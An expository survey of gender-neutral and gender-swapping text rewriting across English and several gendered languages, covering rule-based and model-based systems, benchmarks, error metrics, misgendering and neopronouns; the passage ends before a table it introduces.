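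*MisgenderMender* (Hossain, Dev and Singh, 2024) had people judge edits to sentences that referred to a public figure with the wrong gender. GPT-4 was given each sentence and the terms that person uses, which could be masculine, feminine or neutral. It corrected the wording in 97% of cases and made unnecessary edits in 4.6%. A simple set of rules, which replaced every word of the wrong gender regardless of the sentence's meaning, corrected 78.7% and made unnecessary edits in 28.1%. In a sentence that disagreed with people who think of a woman as a man, the rules changed "man" to "woman", which reversed the meaning. One of GPT-4's worst edits added an invented sentence about a film actor before one about a missionary born in 1846.

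The risk of unwanted changes still leads some developers to choose rules. *Matriarchy Classics* (2026) describes a rule-based program that swaps the genders in classic novels rather than making the text neutral. Its rules can change only the words on a list, whereas a language model might change any word in the book. Human reviewers corrected about 15 of the 7,104 sentences in *Pride and Prejudice* (0.2%), but they read only excerpts, so the true error rate may be higher. In *The Great Gatsby*, which they read in full, they corrected 42 of 3,407 sentences (1.2%).

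These comparisons use GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which are several generations behind the best models of late 2026. Newer models probably make fewer unrelated changes, but there seem to be no published word error rates for them on the English test sets. *ProText* (2026), a benchmark for misgendering in longer texts, provides examples of neutral wording instead of scores. When GPT and Gemini models reworked posts that didn't state the writer's gender, they sometimes referred to the writer as "an individual" or "the customer" and used "their".

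### Models that write the training pairs

Language models can also replace the rules in forward augmentation. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* describes two English datasets from 2026 that rely on them. For the first, Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, wrote neutral versions of existing gendered sentences. The researchers tested several prompts on 100 hand-annotated sentences, and with the best prompt the model was right 96% of the time. When it was wrong, it had usually neutralised too much.

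That is close to the share of sentences that Sun and colleagues' rules got exactly right in Rarrick and colleagues' test, though the two figures were measured on different sentences. A prompt covers more kinds of wording than a short word list, but this one also replaces names ("Mary" may become "Alex"), and a network trained on such pairs would learn to do the same.

For the second dataset, GPT-4o wrote 25,800 new sentences, a third feminine, a third masculine and a third neutral. Each contains one term from a list, such as "adwoman" or "advertising executive", and at least one matching pronoun. The sentences aren't versions of one another, so they can show a model what neutral English looks like but can't directly train a rewriter. Two annotators checked 200 sentences from each dataset and found that at least 95% matched their gender label.

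### Steering a model from the inside

The researchers built these datasets to find out where a language model handles gender. Each layer of such a model contains thousands of neurons, units that respond more or less strongly to each piece of text. The researchers ran feminine, masculine and neutral sentences through two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and looked for neurons that respond mainly to one of the three. One of their measures is the effect size:

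d = (mean response to one gender − mean response to the other two) / pooled standard deviation

They also compared how often each neuron was active and the relative size of its responses. On the larger dataset, 78% of the neurons they selected in Qwen were in the first six of its 28 layers, while 47% of those selected in Llama were in the first six of its 32 layers.

They then prompted each model to rewrite a sentence as feminine, masculine or neutral while they switched off the neurons for the other two categories. They measured the effect by the percentage of words in the output that came from lists of feminine, masculine and neutral terms.

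The neurons had very little effect on neutral rewriting because the ordinary prompt had already removed nearly all the gendered words. The best result was Qwen's on the larger dataset, where neutral terms rose from 14.19% to 14.42% of all words and masculine terms fell from 0.95% to 0.92%. On the smaller dataset, Qwen's share of neutral terms barely changed. Llama's share of neutral terms fell by 0.31 percentage points on the larger dataset and stayed the same on the smaller one.

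Human judges saw a clearer benefit from steering across all three targets together. The two annotators found that 85% and 87% of the outputs expressed the requested gender without steering, compared with 99% and 94% with it. One annotator found that steered outputs preserved the meaning slightly more often, while the other found that they did so less often, 86% of the time compared with 93% without steering. The study gives no separate human scores for neutral rewrites and no word error rate, so its results can't be compared with those of the 2021 systems.

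Its examples of neutral rewriting show steering both helping and hurting. For "The chairwoman announced her decision to the board members", the prompt alone produced "the decision", which loses whose decision it was, and steering restored "their decision". But for "The fireman rescued the child and carried him to safety", the prompt alone produced a correct neutral sentence, while steering produced the ungrammatical "The firefighter rescued the child escape and ensured their safety".

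## What English rewriting gets wrong about the people in a text

English rewriting models often make it unclear who did what and use "they" for people who use other pronouns. This happens because the models treat everyone in a text alike and have no information about which pronouns people use for themselves. An error rate below 1% means that nearly every word matches a human rewrite, but it doesn't measure either problem.

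### Sentences about two people

Sun and colleagues wanted to rewrite only sentences about one person, so they discarded sentences with both masculine and feminine pronouns. This filter removes "She told him that he had her keys" but keeps "She told her that she had her keys", which is also about two people. In their model card, a short document about a model's intended use, they call the rewriter "not suitable for generic text that has not been preselected" for single individuals. Most news reports, stories and emails mention several people, so this restriction excludes much of what a user might want to rewrite.

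Vanmassenhove and colleagues don't exclude sentences about several people, but their rewriter gives everyone the same pronoun. It works on one sentence at a time and can't change one person's pronouns while keeping another's. It would turn the first example into "They told them that they had their keys".

In the original, gender shows who is who. If the pronouns refer only to the two people in the sentence, it has one reading: the man had the woman's keys. In the neutral version, the second "they" can be the speaker or the listener, and so can "their", which gives 2 × 2 = 4 readings:

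- The listener had the speaker's keys (the original meaning).
- The listener had the listener's own keys.
- The speaker had the listener's keys.
- The speaker had the speaker's own keys.

"They" can also be plural. If each of the last two pronouns can refer to either person or to both, there are 3 × 3 = 9 readings. If the speaker and the listener can also each be a group, there are 4 × 9 = 36. Context will usually rule out most of these readings, but the original sentence was clear without it.

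Some of this ambiguity arises whenever two people share a pronoun. "She told her that she had her keys" has the same four readings, but the plural readings occur only with "they".

Word error rate can't show when rewriting has made a pronoun ambiguous, because the human reference is just as ambiguous as the program's output. Vanmassenhove and colleagues' neural rewriter scored a perfect 0.00% on WinoBias+, whose sentences mention two people by occupation, such as "The laborer handed the application to the editor because she wanted the job". After rewriting, "they wanted the job" could refer to both people, but the output counts as correct because it matches the reference. Rarrick and colleagues prefer to count exact matches, since a single wrong word barely changes the word error rate, but this method also counts ambiguous output as correct when it matches an ambiguous reference.

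A rewriter that could change one person at a time would avoid much of this. "She told them that they had her keys" hides the listener's gender and still makes clear whose keys they are. *Evaluating Gender Bias in the Translation of Gender-Neutral Languages into English* outlines a method that groups pronouns by the person they refer to, chooses a gender for each group, then applies the usual replacement rules. With three options per person, "She gave him her umbrella" has nine versions, counting the original. The grouping step is coreference resolution, which is harder than replacing words. Programs that make everyone neutral can skip it, and Vanmassenhove and colleagues left rewriting for specific people to future work.

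### When gender is part of the meaning

Sometimes a writer mentions gender because it matters. The same study gives the example "He plays piano while she watches tv", a translation of a Turkish sentence about a man and a woman. The neutral version, "They play piano while they watch tv", sounds as if the same people are doing both, and it leaves out genders that the Turkish sentence states.

Other sentences have no accurate neutral version. Changing "woman" to "person" in "She was the first woman to lead the company" makes the sentence false if men led the company before her. Changing only the pronoun gives "They were the first woman to lead the company", which still reveals the gender. A rewriter should leave such a sentence alone or warn the user.

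The neutral text is also hard to convert back. Rarrick and colleagues left translations with "they" out of the inputs for their rewriting test because singular "they" is hard to tell from plural "they". Anyone who may need the original information should therefore keep the original text.

### Neutral wording as misgendering

Misgendering means referring to someone with words that don't match their gender. "They" can misgender someone, though the usual examples are "he" for a woman or "she" for a non-binary person. Suppose an article profiles a trans woman who has asked people to call her "she". A rewriter that changes every "she" to "they" removes the pronoun she asked for. *ProText* acknowledges in a footnote that this may count as misgendering, and calls it a known microaggression against transgender and non-binary people.

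"They" makes no false statement about anyone's gender. That is a convincing defense when a program hides the gender of every job applicant, since it treats them all alike and the purpose is clear. It is weaker for the profile, because readers may take the change as a refusal to accept that the subject is a woman.

Models don't always treat people alike, either. In the *ProText* tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash changed "he" to "they" for a male florist and a male hairdresser. The researchers saw this kind of change when a person's gender went against the occupation's stereotype or the occupation had none, but not when the person fit the stereotype, as a female florist does.

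One safeguard is to rewrite only generic references, such as "he" for any applicant, and leave pronouns for known people unchanged. This avoids the problem in principle, but the program has to recognise which references are generic. Another safeguard is to let the user choose between all-female, all-male and all-neutral versions, as in the translation remedy described earlier. That works in a translation app, but not when a program rewrites millions of sentences of training data with nobody there to choose. When a sentence refers to two people, the three versions also omit six of the nine possible combinations of female, male and neutral pronouns.

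Letting the user choose for each person covers every combination. It also fits the conditions Sun and colleagues set for their own work, which are that people should be able to state their pronouns and that inferring pronouns nobody has given is an "anti-goal" for a system. Models can already use stated pronouns well, as GPT-4 did in Hossain and colleagues' test. The best default for a named person is therefore to keep the pronouns in the text, unless the user gives different ones or wants to hide the person's gender.

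### Grammar correction and singular they

Grammar correction systems sometimes mistake singular "they" for an error. Lund and colleagues suspected that this happens because the systems' training text contains far more plural "they" than singular. Training on sentences from the 2021 rewriters might not help, because a reader could take many of the pronouns in them as plural. Lund and colleagues' rules therefore require a clearly singular noun or name.

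Unlike the 2021 teams, they also left words such as "fireman" unchanged. People use "they" for someone they have just called a fireman, but such sentences are probably rare in training text. The correction system they examined seemed especially likely to "correct" singular they when the sentence contained a gendered noun.

The researchers took their 195 test sentences from a standard grammar-correction set of 4,384 and checked the versions with singular "they" by hand. For comparison, they swapped masculine and feminine words in 556 sentences. The table gives the change in F0.5, the accuracy score for corrections, in percentage points.

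| Correction system | With singular they | With genders swapped |
|---|---|---|
| GECToR | −9.54 | −0.27 |
| BART | −6.23 | +0.18 |
| EditScorer | −6.44 | −0.96 |

Swapping genders made almost no difference, so the systems had a specific problem with singular they. Further training of GECToR supports the explanation that it had seen too few examples of singular they. Adding 50,000 gender-swapped sentences to its training data barely reduced the gap, from 5.86 points to 5.44, while adding the same number of sentences with singular they closed most of it. GECToR's score on the full test set stayed about the same, so it didn't get worse at other corrections.

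Lund and colleagues warn against using their rules directly on text that users will see, because a wrong change could misgender someone. A mistake in one of 50,000 training sentences does much less harm. Grammarly, where the three researchers worked, calls additional training data only a partial solution and also uses hard-coded rules in its products to prevent misgendering.

### How well language models understand they

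Rewriting for one person at a time requires working out whom "they" refers to. Older coreference programs did this poorly. Lund and colleagues cite a 2021 test on texts about non-binary people, in which 35% of the pronouns were singular they. The best program's F1 score, which combines missed and false links, was 34.3%, compared with 60% on a standard test.

Recent language models do much better on a related task. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) had 73 people and more than 40 model-prompt combinations classify 174 uses of "they" on Reddit as plural, generic ("any expert worth their salt") or about one specific person ("our lawyer and their trainees"). A rewriter that changes only generic references would similarly need to distinguish generic from specific uses of "he".

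The best model, Kimi K3, was right 94.5% of the time. A majority vote among 48 of the annotators reached 86.2%, and the best individual annotator reached 95.7% on a smaller share of the comments. Most individuals did worse than the vote, and even the 20 annotators whom Hartmann selected for attention and accuracy averaged only 78.5%. Kimi K3 made no mistakes with plural "they" and was least accurate when "they" referred to a specific person, the use that matters most for misgendering.

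Hartmann left out comments in which the meaning of "they" was completely unclear, so the test doesn't show whether a model would detect that "They told them that they had their keys" is ambiguous. Looking up more context didn't reliably help. In one set-up, GPT-5 was right 94% of the time when it used only the comment and 84% when it opened the surrounding discussion. Part of the difference may be because it opened the discussion for harder comments.

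A model also has to choose "they" when it writes. *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs* (2025) found that English models assign a higher probability to "he" than to "they" after a neutral singular noun. Singular they is harder for a model to recognise when it is far from its noun. In *FairTranslate* (2025), the small model Gemma 2 2B translated singular they as a French plural more than 80% of the time when a long passage separated it from the person's occupation.

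### Gender in longer rewrites

*ProText* tests whether models preserve, remove or invent gender when they rewrite a whole message. It contains 640 English texts, averaging 66 words, written by 100 native speakers from Ireland, India and the United States. Each text is mainly about one person, whom the writer identifies by name in 200 texts, by occupation in 180, by a title such as "Mrs." in 130 and by a family term such as "husband" in 130. These words may suggest a man, a woman or neither, and the text may use "he", "she", "they" or no pronoun for the person.

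In April 2025 the researchers asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rewrite every text in a journalistic style and in a humorous one. A model could keep the original pronouns, use neutral ones or avoid pronouns. It was not allowed to add a gendered pronoun that the original didn't contain, which the researchers call gendering, or to change the person's gender. Another language model graded the results, and people checked them.

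The models changed the gender in fewer than 5% of cases when the original used "he" or "she", but they often added a gendered pronoun when it used "they" or no pronoun. This happened most often with titles and family terms and least often with occupations, perhaps because developers have concentrated on occupations, which are common in bias tests. The added pronouns followed stereotypes, with "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. For neutral terms such as "healthcare worker", the models chose "he" more often than "she".

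When one writer used "they" for a "Mrs. Thompson", GPT-4o changed it to "she" in its own sentences but kept "they" inside a quotation. In a further 2.2% of the data, there were mistakes about people outside the main test or about how many people were meant. Gemini turned "Mr. Jackson next door. They seem fine" into a remark about "the Jacksons". GPT-4o changed "the husband" of a man named Eli to "her husband", apparently treating anyone with a husband as a woman.

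Neither prompt asked the model to preserve neutral wording, so a more specific instruction might prevent some of these errors. Newer models may also make fewer errors. Still, someone who makes a text neutral and then asks a model to change its style should check the pronouns again. *ProText* also has nearly the same limit of one person per text as Sun and colleagues' data, because the writers found texts about several people confusing. The researchers noticed informally that models sometimes mix up people's genders in such texts.

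### Neopronouns

Neopronouns, such as "ze" (object form "zir") and "xe" (object form "xem"), are newer pronouns that some people use instead of "he", "she" or "they". They don't share a form with a common plural pronoun, so "She told zir that ze had her keys" is as clear as the original sentence. Sun and colleagues wanted language models to learn such forms, but neither 2021 rewriter produces them, and Lund and colleagues left them out of their study. The 2021 rules replace only the gendered pronouns on their lists, so they should leave an existing "ze" alone, though a language model might change it.

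*Do They Understand Them?* (Tang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) told five models a person's pronouns and asked them to fill in a missing one. The test covered "he", "she", "they" and eight sets of neopronouns. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the prompt contained no worked examples.

| Model | he | they | ze | Range for the eight neopronoun sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3 | 98.2 | 97.1 | 95.3–98.9 |
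| Claude 4 Sonnet | 90.2 | 99.1 | 99.4 | 92.9–100 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.3 | 94.2 | 80.2 | 64.9–85.4 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 88.8 | 64.4 | 70.4 | 49.1–73.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.0 | 24.0 | 31.2 | 1.2–70.0 |

In the 2023 version of this benchmark, models averaged 31.0% for "they" and only 7.6% for neopronouns. The best models of 2025 had almost solved the task. DeepSeek-V3's low scores probably have little to do with neopronouns, since it also failed with "he". With examples in the prompt, its scores rose to 99.7% for "they" and 97.3% for "ze".

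Filling in a blank is easier than using a pronoun throughout a text, and a model that can do one can't always do the other. *Agree to Disagree?* (Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) compared the pronoun that six open models rated most likely in a blank with the one they used when writing freely. The two results conflicted in 20.2% of cases, and in 24.2% for "xe".

The researchers then read 2,400 outputs and found problems that counting pronouns would not reveal. Models often avoided pronouns by repeating a name or occupation, and Llama 3.1 70B did this especially often for people who use "xe". Some models added other gendered words. Some wrote that Elizabeth was a girl even after a statement that Elizabeth's pronouns were "he/him/his".

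*Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) found that when models replaced a neopronoun, most substituted "he" or "she". "Xe" and "ze" tended to become "she", and "thon" often became "he". A gender-neutral rewriter that does this adds a gender that the original text didn't contain, which is the opposite of what it should do.

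## Why the English method fails where most words carry gender

The sentence "All the senators have been informed" has no gendered words, so an English rewriter leaves it unchanged. In the Italian equivalent, five of the six words are masculine. *Gender-Neutral Rewriting in Italian* (Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to explain why the task is harder in Italian.

| Italian | *Tutti* | *i* | *senatori* | *sono* | *stati* | *informati* |
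|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | all | the | senators | have | been | informed |
| Masculine form | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

Their neutral version is *Ogni membro del Senato ha ricevuto l'informazione* ("Every member of the Senate has received the information"), which shares no words with the original. The noun changes, the plural becomes singular, and "have been informed" becomes "has received the information". The new verb avoids a masculine participle, because Italian participles agree with the subject after *essere* ("to be") but not after *avere* ("to have").

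*Membro* is itself a masculine noun but, like the feminine French *la personne*, it has the same form for a man and a woman.

The English systems rely on four things that languages like Italian lack: a short list of gendered words, one neutral replacement for most of them, repairs that rarely go beyond a verb, and a single reference to score against.

### No neutral form to substitute

Most languages with grammatical gender have no neutral pronoun as well established as singular they. French has a masculine and a feminine word for "they" (*ils* and *elles*), and German *sie* means both "they" and "she".

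Nouns have the same problem. *Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models* (Vanmassenhove, 2024) lists four French translations of "teacher": the masculine *enseignant*, the feminine *enseignante*, the combined form *enseignant-e* and the neutral *le personnel enseignant* ("the teaching staff"). The neutral one refers to a group, so it can't replace "teacher" in "my teacher is ill".

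Even a noun with only one form may need a gendered article. Spanish *pensionista* ("pensioner") is the same for a man and a woman, but "the pensioners" has to be either *los pensionistas* or *las pensionistas*. Spanish has no standard gender-neutral article to use instead.

Some writers invent neutral endings, such as *tutt@* for *tutti* ("all") in Italian. According to Piergentili and colleagues, people use these forms mostly on social media and in online LGBTQIA+ communities, and they are generally not accepted in formal writing. A program could apply such an ending by rule, but many users couldn't publish the result.

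The list of words to replace is also much longer than in English. For *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025), linguists marked every gendered word referring to people in 1,500 sentences per language from European Parliament debates. They found 613 different words in German, 644 in Spanish, 743 in Greek and 802 in Italian. Bartl and Leavy needed a far larger sample to compile an English list of similar length. More sentences would add more words, since almost any Italian adjective or participle that can describe a person may need changing.

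### Agreement across the sentence

Replacing one noun can force changes in many other words, because they have to agree with it. When Doyen and Todirascu turn *les lecteurs assidus* ("avid readers") into *le lectorat assidu* ("the avid readership"), the verb also has to change, from the plural *financent* ("fund") to the singular *finance*. If the next sentence begins with *ils* ("they"), it now has to begin with *il* ("it"), and a program that works on one sentence at a time will miss this. In English, "they" would work for both the readers and the readership.

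The same thing happens in German. In one sentence from Savoldi and colleagues, a speaker expects a promise from *dem Herrn Kommissar* ("the Commissioner", with the title "Mr") that *er* ("he") will be vigilant. The translators replaced the man's title with *Kommissionsmitglied* ("member of the Commission"), a neuter noun, so they also had to change *er* to *es* ("it").

A program has to find every word that depends on the replaced noun, correct its form and leave all other words unchanged. Savoldi and colleagues point out that the dependent words are often not next to each other. Doyen and Todirascu's French rules gave only about 75% of the dependent words the correct form. Amrhein and colleagues describe a rule-based German program that needed a parser, coreference resolution, a tool to recognise names, analysis of word forms and a database of inflections. English rewriters use only a parser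 and either a language model or a grammar checker.

### Gender on the speaker and the listener

English rewriters can ignore "I" and "you" because neither these pronouns nor the words around them reveal gender. In Spanish, a man says *Estoy confundido* ("I am confused") and a woman says *Estoy confundida*. Similarly, "Are you ready?" is *¿Estás listo?* when addressed to a man and *¿Estás lista?* when addressed to a woman. These examples come from *Generating Gender Augmented Data for NLP* (Jain, Popovic and colleagues, 2021), which deals with short conversational sentences.

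None of these sentences contains a pronoun. Sun and colleagues found their gendered English sentences by searching for pronouns such as "he" and "her", and a similar search in Spanish would miss all four. If a sentence mentions both the speaker and the listener, each can be masculine or feminine, so Alhafni and colleagues generate four versions of an Arabic sentence.

Neutralising such a sentence usually means rephrasing it. Piergentili and colleagues give the example *Spero di essere stato chiaro su questo punto* ("I hope I have been clear on this point"), in which *stato* and *chiaro* are both masculine. The neutral version is *Spero di avere espresso con chiarezza questo punto* ("I hope I have expressed this point clearly"). As in the senators example, the writer switched from *essere* to *avere*, and the adjective *chiaro* became the noun *chiarezza* ("clarity").

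This works well because the two sentences mean almost the same thing. *Estoy confundido* is harder to rewrite. *Tengo dudas* ("I have doubts") is neutral, but someone can have doubts without being confused.

### People and things

English usually uses "he" and "she" for people and "it" for things, so a program can replace every "he" without checking what the pronoun refers to. In languages with grammatical gender, the same forms are used for both people and things, so a program first has to determine which one a form refers to.

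Amrhein and colleagues give the example of German *Leiter*, which can mean "leader" or "ladder". The article before the noun doesn't always show which is meant. *Wir suchen die Leiter* can mean "We are looking for the leaders" or "We are looking for the ladder", and nothing in the sentence shows which is right. A rewriter should change the sentence only if it means the leaders.

Spanish adjectives cause the same difficulty even without a noun. *¿Está completa?* ("Is it complete?") may refer to a form or a list mentioned earlier, in which case the feminine ending has nothing to do with a person. Similarly, *Lo veo* can mean "I see him" or "I see it".

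Jain and colleagues chose not to distinguish people from things. Their program offers both the masculine and the feminine version whenever the sentence doesn't contain the noun that decides the gender. This is reasonable for their purpose because a user can pick the version that fits. But a neutral rewriter that did the same would also try to remove gender from references to things, such as ladders and lists.

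Amrhein and colleagues' backward augmentation avoids the problem in training. Writers use gender-fair forms for leaders but not for ladders, so the forms in the text mark which nouns refer to people.

### Neutral nouns with a different meaning

English "firefighter" means the same as "fireman" apart from the gender, but many neutral nouns in other languages are less exact substitutes. Doyen and Todirascu's dictionary offers several collective nouns for *soldats* ("soldiers"), including *armée* ("army"), *bataillon* ("battalion"), *infanterie* ("infantry") and *régiment* ("regiment"). An army is much larger than a battalion, and the infantry is only part of an army. A program would have to know which soldiers the writer meant to choose correctly, and sometimes no collective noun fits, as in "three soldiers were injured", which can't become "three armies were injured".

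Doyen and Todirascu left some collective nouns out of their dictionary. They excluded *duo* and *trio* because these apply only to groups of two and three, and *troupe* because it can mean either soldiers or performers.

Human experts also sometimes change the meaning. When Savoldi and colleagues asked professional translators for a neutral version of a Spanish sentence that begins *Los pensionistas están a favor* ("Pensioners are in favour"), one wrote *Hay pensionistas que están a favor* ("There are pensioners who are in favour"). This removes the masculine article but turns a claim about pensioners in general into a claim about some of them, which is a substantial change in a political debate.

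### Many correct answers

Experts rarely neutralise a sentence in the same way because there are so many ways to rephrase it. When three translators per language neutralised the same 200 sentences for Savoldi and colleagues, their solutions were identical in only 9.3% of cases in German, 11% in Spanish, 13.5% in Italian and 14.9% in Greek. Half of the English originals stated a person's gender, which makes a neutral version more awkward and may have reduced agreement. In English, by contrast, reference sentences by different people differ mostly in a few known choices, such as "themself" or "themselves".

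This makes word error rate misleading. The table shows the Italian versions of the opening words about pensioners. The last column uses the third translator's version as the reference.

| Version | Italian | Literal meaning | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | *I pensionati sono favorevoli* | The pensioners (masculine) are in favour | 67% |
| Translator 1 | *Le persone pensionate sono favorevoli* | Pensioned people are in favour | 33% |
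| Translator 2 | *Chi percepisce una pensione è favorevole* | Whoever receives a pension is in favour | 83% |
| Translator 3 | *Le persone in pensione sono favorevoli* | People in retirement are in favour | 0% |

The second translator's version is neutral and correct, yet it scores worse than the masculine original. A program could therefore score better by leaving the original unchanged than by rewriting it well. BLEU has the same weakness, so Piergentili and colleagues measure neutrality and preservation of meaning separately.

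Users also disagree about which gender-neutral forms they want. One French organisation may prefer *enseignant-e*, while another rejects any new spelling and wants *le personnel enseignant*. English style guides disagree over "chair" and "chairperson", but both are ordinary words, and either fits into the same sentence. A French program needs a convention to follow before it can rewrite anything, and if its output is scored against a reference written in one convention, the other is counted as wrong.

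### What the 2021 teams expected

Sun and colleagues hoped that their "lightweight methodology" would scale to other languages, and looked forward to future work on those with "greater morphological complexity". Vanmassenhove and colleagues thought an extension to other languages was possible in theory, but noted that few languages had "a crystallized approach" to neutral pronouns and endings.

The cautious view has held up better, although part of the method transfers. Also in 2021, Jain and colleagues applied the combination of rules and a neural network to Spanish. They checked a sample of the rules' output by hand and had to correct only about 6% of the sentences. But these sentences had at most ten words, and the program switched between masculine and feminine forms, which Spanish already has.

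Vanmassenhove later suggested that rules could also help to produce neutral alternatives, because gender agreement is fairly systematic. The Spanish result supports her on agreement, at least in short sentences. Given the noun, a program can work out most of the endings. But agreement rules don't determine which neutral noun to use, or whether the sentence needs a different verb instead. Vanmassenhove considers a single solution for all languages very unlikely, since they mark gender in different places.

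If this explanation is right, the English method should work for pronouns in a language that has a neutral pronoun and little gender agreement. Swedish and Dutch allow a partial test.

### Swedish

Swedish has *han* ("he"), *hon* ("she") and the neutral pronoun *hen*, which has the same two uses as singular *they*. *How Conservative are Language Models?* (Brandl, Cui and Søgaard, 2022) dates the political introduction of *hen* to 2013.

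In one of their examples, a 70-year-old has vacuumed the living room, and the next sentence is *Han skulle få besök på kvällen* ("He would have visitors in the evening"). The neutral version, *Hen skulle få besök på kvällen*, changes only the pronoun. Swedish is even easier than English here, because its verbs have the same form for every subject. It also has separate words for the two uses of "her", *henne* for the object and *hennes* for the possessive, so a program doesn't have to determine which use is meant.

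Language models are worse at predicting text that contains *hen*. Brandl and colleagues ran 384 pairs of sentences through a Swedish version of BERT, an older type of language model, and the perplexity was 1.8 times as high with *hen* as with *han* or *hon*. In English, "they" raised it by a factor of 1.49. The language tools a rewriter depends on could therefore make more mistakes with *hen*, but more training data may solve this. *Transforming Dutch* (Van Boven, Du and Nguyen, 2024) cites a Swedish study of part-of-speech tagging in which adding *hen* to 2% of the training sentences was enough to close the gap.

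Neither finding comes from a test of a Swedish rewriter, so there is no error rate to compare with the English ones. But the examples show that pronouns can be replaced in Swedish without rephrasing.

### Dutch

Dutch can't simply copy singular *they*, because *zij* means both "she" and "they". In 2016, 500 members of the Dutch transgender community voted on a neutral pronoun and chose *hen*, until then a plural form meaning "them". Many non-binary people now use either *hen* or *die*, which otherwise means "that" or "who".

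The Dutch gender-neutral pronoun *hen* takes a singular verb, as *hij* ("he") does, so a program that replaces *hij* with *hen* can leave the verb unchanged. Van Boven and colleagues give the example *Noa geeft hun studieboeken weg omdat hen is afgestudeerd* ("Noa gives their study books away because they have graduated"), where Dutch has the singular *is* and English has "have".

Van Boven and colleagues wrote such a program to test how well coreference software handles the new pronouns. It replaced pronouns and gendered nouns and swapped people's names for codes. A manual check of 1,111 replacements found 17 errors (1.53%). This figure isn't a word error rate, and it also covers masculine and feminine versions of the text. Hand-checked labels for names in the corpus also made the task easier. Even so, replacement by rule works for most of what they changed.

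The nouns caused more trouble. Dutch has no everyday word for "sibling", and a cousin is either a *neef* (male) or a *nicht* (female). *Vrouw* means both "woman" and "wife", and the program always replaced it with *persoon* ("person"). A sentence about a man who finds his wife and his mother in Folkestone ended up with "his person and his parent". The program also couldn't change the article when a replacement needed a different one, as when *de dochter* ("the daughter") becomes *het kind* ("the child").

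Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, explain that Dutch job titles such as *leraar* ("teacher") were originally masculine but now often serve for everyone, while *lerares* refers only to a woman. Clearly neutral words such as *leerkracht*, also "teacher", are relatively rare. Speakers in the Netherlands increasingly prefer unmarked forms like *leraar*, but in Flanders the feminine forms are more common and more accepted. Replacing *lerares* with *leraar* may therefore seem less natural to a Flemish reader than to a Dutch one. The unmarked form can also still suggest a man.

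Dutch fits this explanation. Its pronouns are as easy to replace as English ones, but its nouns raise the same problems of missing neutral forms, changes of meaning and competing conventions.

### Languages without grammatical gender

Turkish, Finnish and Hungarian words can take many different endings, but none of these endings shows gender, so a rewriter has almost nothing to change. "Morphological complexity", the term Sun and colleagues used, is therefore a poor guide to how hard a language is to neutralise.

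In Hungarian, *ő olvas* can mean "he reads" or "she reads" because neither the pronoun nor the verb marks gender. Rarrick and colleagues note that when pronouns are the only gendered words in an English translation from such a language, the original usually has no gender marking.

Some nouns still indicate a person's gender, but they can be easy to neutralise. *Evaluating Gender Bias in the Translation of Gender-Neutral Languages into English* explains that the Turkish word *kardeş* means "sibling" and that adding *kız* ("girl") makes it "sister". A rewriter can delete *kız* and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged.

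## Switching between masculine and feminine forms in Arabic and Spanish

Reinflection switches a sentence between masculine and feminine forms. Both forms already exist, so a program mainly has to find the words that mark a person's gender and change them consistently. It doesn't need a neutral form, which most languages with grammatical gender lack. The task shows how well software can repair agreement, but someone has to tell the program which gender to use.

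### Arabic sentences about the speaker

Machine translation into Arabic often turns "I am a doctor" into the masculine *ana tabib* and "I am a nurse" into the feminine *ana mumarrida*. *Automatic Gender Identification and Reinflection in Arabic* (Habash, Bouamor and Chung, 2019) describes a program that adds the form in the other gender. It handles only words that refer to "I".

The Arabic dataset began with 11,240 film subtitles. In 91% of them, nothing in the written Arabic showed the speaker's gender. Of the rest, 636 were masculine and 362 feminine. Four native speakers wrote the opposite-gender version of each gendered sentence, replacing words one for one. They treated all names as neutral and did not assume that couples were heterosexual, so "That's my wife" did not count as masculine.

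The program first uses a classifier to label the sentence as masculine, feminine or unmarked. If the label conflicts with the requested gender, a neural network rewrites the sentence letter by letter. On the subtitles, this raised the BLEU score from 97.05 for unchanged text to 98.2 for masculine targets and 98.3 for feminine ones. A single network without the classifier scored about 96, lower than the unchanged text.

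The single network did better than the two-step program on Google Translate's output, perhaps because the classifier had not been trained on machine-translated text. In Google's translations, the classifier labeled ten sentences masculine for every one it labeled feminine, compared with fewer than two in the original subtitles.

The next system, by Alhafni, Habash and Bouamor (2020), in *Gender-Aware Reinflection using Linguistically Enhanced Neural Models*, uses one network for both directions. The network receives the requested gender as an input, along with information about each word's grammatical gender from a dictionary-based analyser. The researchers also adopted F0.5, the score for grammar correction, which is more informative than BLEU here. Precision (P) is the share of the program's changes that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of the necessary changes that it makes:

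F0.5 = (1.25 × P × R) / (0.25 × P + R)

The new network had a precision of 79.0% and a recall of 60.3%, which gives an F0.5 score of 74.4, compared with 70.8 for the 2019 program. Unchanged text scores zero on this measure. The two systems' BLEU scores differ by only 0.2 points, and neither shows that the better system misses about four in ten of the necessary changes. Of 128 wrong words the researchers examined, 68% were words the network should have changed but didn't. A few others were nonsense, such as *qqq* for *qaliq* ("worried").

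### Adding the listener

*The Arabic Parallel Gender Corpus 2.0* (Alhafni, Habash and Bouamor, 2021) extended the data to cover the gender of the person or group addressed as "you". In film dialogue, the listener's gender matters more than the speaker's. Of the subtitle sentences collected for the corpus, 30% marked only the listener's gender and 5.3% only the speaker's.

After the researchers balanced masculine and feminine forms, the corpus had 80,326 sentences. Each has four versions, for a male or female speaker and a male or female listener, though the versions are identical if the sentence has no gendered words. Professional linguists again replaced words one for one, so the versions line up exactly. Comparing them shows which words mark gender, only 9.7% of the total, and whether they mark the speaker's or the listener's gender.

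The one-for-one rule sometimes changes which person a sentence refers to. For example, it turns "I'm right here, dad" into "I'm right here, mom", which is fine as training data but would be a mistake in a translated film.

Alhafni and colleagues used this corpus for their 2022 system, in which the user states the gender of both speaker and listener. In one of their examples, a woman tells a group of women, "Really glad to know you, ladies". The table shows how the sentence changes for a male speaker and male listeners.

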